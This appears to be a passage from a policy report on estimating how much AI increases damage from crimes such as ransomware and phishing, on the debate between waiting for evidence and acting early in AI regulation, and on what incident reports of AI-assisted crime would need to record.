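- Target uplift is the extent to which AI lets attackers take on larger, richer or better-defended victims. It has no formula, so the researchers compared similar attacks on small and large targets.

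For example, suppose 100 groups each attack 20 companies a year, 5 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly damage is $20 million. With AI, 120 groups each make 30 attempts a year, and 6 percent succeed. Volume uplift is 3,600 / 2,000 = 1.8, and efficacy uplift is 6 / 5 = 1.2. If the damage per success stays the same, yearly damage rises by a factor of 1.8 × 1.2 = 2.16, to $43.2 million.

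Efficacy uplift corresponds to what this report calls success. Volume uplift combines scale with feasibility, because the number of attempts rises both when a group attacks more often and when a group that could not have attacked before begins to do so. To see whether AI is creating new offenders, analysts should therefore count attackers separately from attempts.

Murray and colleagues divide the credit among the factors by applying Shapley's method to the logarithms of the ratios. In the example, volume gets 76 percent of the credit and efficacy 24 percent. With logarithms, the order in which the factors are counted doesn't matter, although it did in the payment fraud example.

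In seven of the nine scenarios, the models' damage estimates were higher with the best AI of October 2025, and higher still with AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. The researchers found no consistent pattern of AI helping amateurs more than experts, or the reverse, and no clear sign that AI led ransomware groups to move from small companies to large ones. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

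### How far to trust the estimates

That advice is sound, because no data connect benchmark scores with the success of real attacks, and the experts had to imagine the connection. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who took part worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts.

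Only the ransomware scenario allowed a comparison between human and simulated experts. The two groups gave similar probabilities for individual steps, but the human estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes more than ten times as high. The human experts also made some odd judgments. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

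In two scenarios, one of them state espionage, existing AI appeared to reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues suggest that unreliable tools might hinder skilled attackers. But they also found that the simulated experts gave narrower uncertainty ranges than the baseline had, which removed some extreme values and lowered the average. At least part of the apparent reduction in damage therefore came from the narrower ranges.

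To check whether reviewers were paying attention, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, and he objected to all three. His objections are reassuring about the baselines, where a specialist can draw on experience, but they don't show that he could forecast the effect of AI. Agreement among experts wouldn't show that either, since they might all share a mistaken belief.

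Evidence from cases and trials could replace some of this judgment. Amateur phishing had the largest estimated increase from existing AI, but neither benchmark tests persuasive writing, so the simulated experts had to infer from hacking tasks how well AI would write to a victim. Czybik and colleagues measured this directly in their phishing trial. AI emails got about 40% as many clicks as an expert's but took about a ninth of the time to produce.

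A risk model could use both figures for an offender who would otherwise write careful emails himself. Records of phishing without AI would help adjust the figures for an amateur, whose own emails are probably worse than the expert's. Case records could also show how much of an offender's time goes into writing. If writing takes half his time, doing it nine times as fast lets him make only 1.8 times as many attempts.

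Cases are most useful for estimating the baseline, and trials for estimating how much AI changes each step. Failed crimes are especially valuable for the baseline, but Murray and colleagues found little public information about them.

Researchers will have to rely on judgment for other inputs for some time, above all for the number of people who will turn to crime because AI makes it easier. They can at least test that judgment. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before uplift trials begin and compare them with the results. One of their models also predicts that when AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks in which it both locks files and threatens to publish them. They expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. If it doesn't appear, the estimates need revising, although better defenses could also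 be the reason, since the models leave out how defenders might respond.

### Acting before cases appear

Governments will have to decide what to do before all of this research is finished. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Some people want evidence of harm before new regulation. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, he said the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado argued for keeping to existing rules until we understand AI's marginal risks. Rishi Bommasani, who helped develop the marginal risk framework, and 16 co-authors argued more narrowly that policies involving a heavy commitment require strong evidence.

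The terrorism researchers Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin warn in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026) that hypothetical attacks draw resources away from real ones, and they cite earlier false alarms as support. In 2009, President Obama warned that terrorists might attack with "a few key strokes on the computer", but no one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization. Exaggerated fear can also do great harm. The idea that terrorists might get weapons of mass destruction was a major part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003.

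The opposing argument is that waiting for the first case is too risky if that case could kill a very large number of people. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. By the exact version of the rule of three, nine successes are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 28 percent on each flight. The successes nevertheless encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings.

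Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by asking for more proof. But an argument can be right even when a company benefits from it. And the Challenger engineers had warnings about the shuttle before anyone had seen it fail, so that case is not really an example of acting without evidence. Red-team tests and uplift trials can provide similar warnings about AI misuse.

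The best reply from those who want evidence first is that people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any technology. A government can't decide which ones to spend money on just by knowing that each would be terrible. Without evidence about feasibility, it will tend to choose the most frightening ones.

The best reply from the other side is that no record of past cases could settle the matter. Suppose a program costs $20 million a year and would halve the chance of an attack that would do $1 trillion in damage. If that chance is one in 10,000 per year, the program prevents an average of $50 million in damage a year, which is more than it costs. If the chance is one in 100,000, the program prevents only $5 million a year, which is less than it costs. By the rule of three, showing that the chance is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 years without an attack. A government that waits for such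 evidence before acting is in effect assuming the lower chance.

In an analysis of Islamic State for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes worst-case scenarios more severe but only moderately affects more likely ones, such as propaganda and operational planning. They add that small gains in efficiency can add up to large effects over time. If they are right, even a large collection of records of ordinary attacks is a poor guide to the worst case. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accordingly counts modeling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence, along with observed harm.

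The two sides agree more on policy than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to assess risks and report incidents. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for incident reporting and monitoring, but did not say what regulators should do about either.

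A reporting rule seems the right place to start because it imposes a fairly small burden and a government can repeal it if it turns out to be useless. Process rules still have drawbacks, and badly designed ones could add to the number of alarming reports that lack baselines. A burdensome or hard-to-reverse restriction needs stronger evidence, such as a trial showing that AI helps with the step that stops most would-be attackers.

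According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI on its core tasks, but the result was too imprecise to show that the safeguards had been unnecessary.

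### What incident reports would need to record

Better incident reports could supply the baselines that existing databases lack. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares the reporting frameworks of the European Commission, the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. All three ask for a timeline and try to quantify how severe the harm was. On causes, the Commission asks for relatively little at first, including "What went wrong with the system?", and leaves definitive causes to a final report. The other two use detailed categories to try to capture causes from the outset.

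The Commission's question, like the Center's test for its annotators, works better for malfunctions than for crimes. Mai and colleagues add that reports of AI-assisted fraud rarely identify the model or describe how existing defenses performed.

To make attribution possible, a report on an AI-involved crime would need to record:

- **The system.** Which model and version the offender used, on what dates, with which tools, and whether its safeguards were working.
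- **The whole script.** Every known step, including those without AI, with unknown steps marked as unknown.
- **The order of events.** When the offender asked for help and when he completed each step, with a range where the date is uncertain.
- **What the AI supplied.** The answers or actions at each step, any refusals, and evidence that the offender used the result.
- **The offender's baseline.** His earlier crimes, skills, money, equipment and accomplices, and the manuals or searches he used.
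- **Failures and interruptions.** What he tried without AI, and what he did after a refusal or a ban.
- **The outcome.** The number of attempts and victims, the losses, and the defense that stopped the crime if it failed.
- **How the case came to light.** Whether it came from a victim, a police search or a company's monitoring, so that analysts can judge what the collection is missing.
- **Two levels of confidence.** One that the offender used AI, and another that it made a difference.

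Nobody will have all of this information at first, so the Commission's staged approach would work well. A short initial report would identify the system and preserve the evidence, and a later one would cover the baseline, which is what the offender could do without AI. Investigators may need a year to establish that baseline, and by then a company with no duty to keep its logs may have deleted them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and the organizations using their systems keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators.

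Full reports on every crime would cost too much, but a random sample would be enough for many purposes. A police force could choose 300 frauds a year at random, whether or not anyone suspected AI, and investigate each one in the same detail. The frauds without AI would provide a comparison group. If AI was necessary in none of the 300, the force could be 95 percent confident that it was necessary in no more than about 1 percent of that year's recorded frauds, provided its investigators would have recognized such a case.

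The public version of a report should leave out technical help that another offender could reuse, but investigators would still need the original.
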